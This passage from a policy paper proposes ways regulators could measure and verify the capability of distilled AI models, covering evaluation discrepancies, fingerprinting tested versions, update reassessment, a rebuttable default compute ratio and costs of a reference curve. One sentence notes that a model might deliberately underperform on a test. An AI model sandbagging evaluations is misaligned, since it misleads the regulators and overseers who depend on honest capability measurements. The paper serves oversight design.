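Outside evaluators may still elicit less capability than the developer can, because they know the model less well. A regulator could therefore use the higher of the developer's and the evaluator's scores. The higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high, so two separate teams should also test each reference model. If the evaluator fine-tunes the student, it should fine-tune the reference models as well.

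Comparing the official result with the developer's public claims takes less work. A regulator can require the developer to submit every score it has published, with the test conditions, and to explain any difference from the official result. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would have to explain why its model scored 88 percent in an advertisement and 85 percent in the evaluation. There may be a good explanation, such as the use of a search engine. If there isn't, the regulator should use the higher score. However, a cautious developer could respond to this check by no longer publishing scores, which would leave customers and researchers with less information.

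A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, whether or not its developer intended this, so a low score alone can't prove that the model is weak.

### Early versions and later improvements

A developer could submit a version from before the last stage of training for testing, then release a stronger one. To guard against this, the evaluator can record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's parameters and compare it with that of the released model. This is easy if anyone can download the model, but if it runs only on the developer's servers, the regulator needs inside access or must run unannounced tests through the public service. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the tested version after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

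Later improvement is harder to control because it is often legitimate. Developers correct faults, add tools and train models further while the models are on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat all of a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life, so an update doesn't count as a new model. If the Commission has accepted that a model poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

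For distilled models, extra compute is a poor measure of whether a change is substantial. DeepSeek greatly improved its 8-billion-parameter student model with almost no extra compute. A rule should instead require reassessment whenever a developer trains the model on another model's outputs, or when a short standard test shows a clear improvement.

Each new version also has to be compared with the last version the regulator assessed. Suppose a rule requires reassessment when an update doubles the figure. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, four updates that each multiply the figure by 1.8 never trigger the rule, even though together they raise it more than tenfold.

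Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. For capability-equivalent compute, the conditions would include the model's parameters, its tools and its limit on thinking time. Models that change every few weeks would need a lot of testing. Automated tests could handle minor updates, with a full evaluation only when the test results change.

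### A default that developers can rebut

Most of these safeguards require the developer's cooperation, and a default equivalence ratio gives the developer a reason to cooperate. The regulator multiplies the student's own compute by the default ratio unless the developer supplies evidence for a lower one. If the default is the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos assume, the example student starts at $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If its developer can support the forecast ratio of 1.3, the figure falls below the European threshold.

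Under this rule, a developer that refuses access keeps the high figure. But a developer whose student has a true ratio of 15 will gladly accept the default of 10, so the regulator still needs the power to measure models itself. The default also burdens honest developers whose students gained little from their teachers, so it is fair only if they can rebut it cheaply, which again depends on free access to the reference models.

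The accounting reports proposed by Casper and colleagues would help to check the starting number. Developers would list the compute for each activity and justify every estimate and exemption. Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer obtains for free, except perhaps those it released itself within the previous six months. Without that exception, a company could publish a half-finished model and continue from it without counting the earlier work. The general exemption would cover the compute used to train an openly available teacher, even a very strong one, but the default ratio would still apply to its student.

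### Who could keep the reference curve

The European Commission's AI Office could maintain the curve with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which already runs a pool of experts that advises on classifying models. In the United States, the Department of Commerce would be a natural choice because it includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could also maintain the curve if the government approved its methods.

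The keeper could pay a university group or an open project such as Marin to train the models, and have another group check the results. But Marin would have to use a hundred times the compute of its largest Delphi model to reach the European threshold.

The table gives rough costs for one edition of the curve. Compute costs are based on Heim and Koessler's price, and each model uses ten times as much compute as the last. The estimates assume that tuning and failed runs double the compute bill, and that 15 staff cost \$4.5 million a year.

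| Largest reference model | Final training runs | Total with tuning and staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | \$0.8 million | \$6 million |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | \$8 million | \$20 million |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | \$78 million | \$160 million |

Using the smallest series would require extrapolating tenfold to reach the European threshold, which is about the limit of what worked in Lourie and colleagues' experiments. Paying for the series that reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP seems worthwhile, because it allows a direct comparison at the threshold and removes most arguments about the fit. Twenty developers sharing the cost would pay \$1 million each. A compulsory fee would be better than voluntary contributions, which would give the largest donors influence over the recipe. The proposed FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them.

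Spending \$160 million every year on the American threshold would be hard to justify for a measure that no law yet uses. A regulator could train the largest model only once every few years and update the smaller ones annually. It would then have to extrapolate somewhat in the years between, and developers could fairly argue that the top of the curve was out of date.
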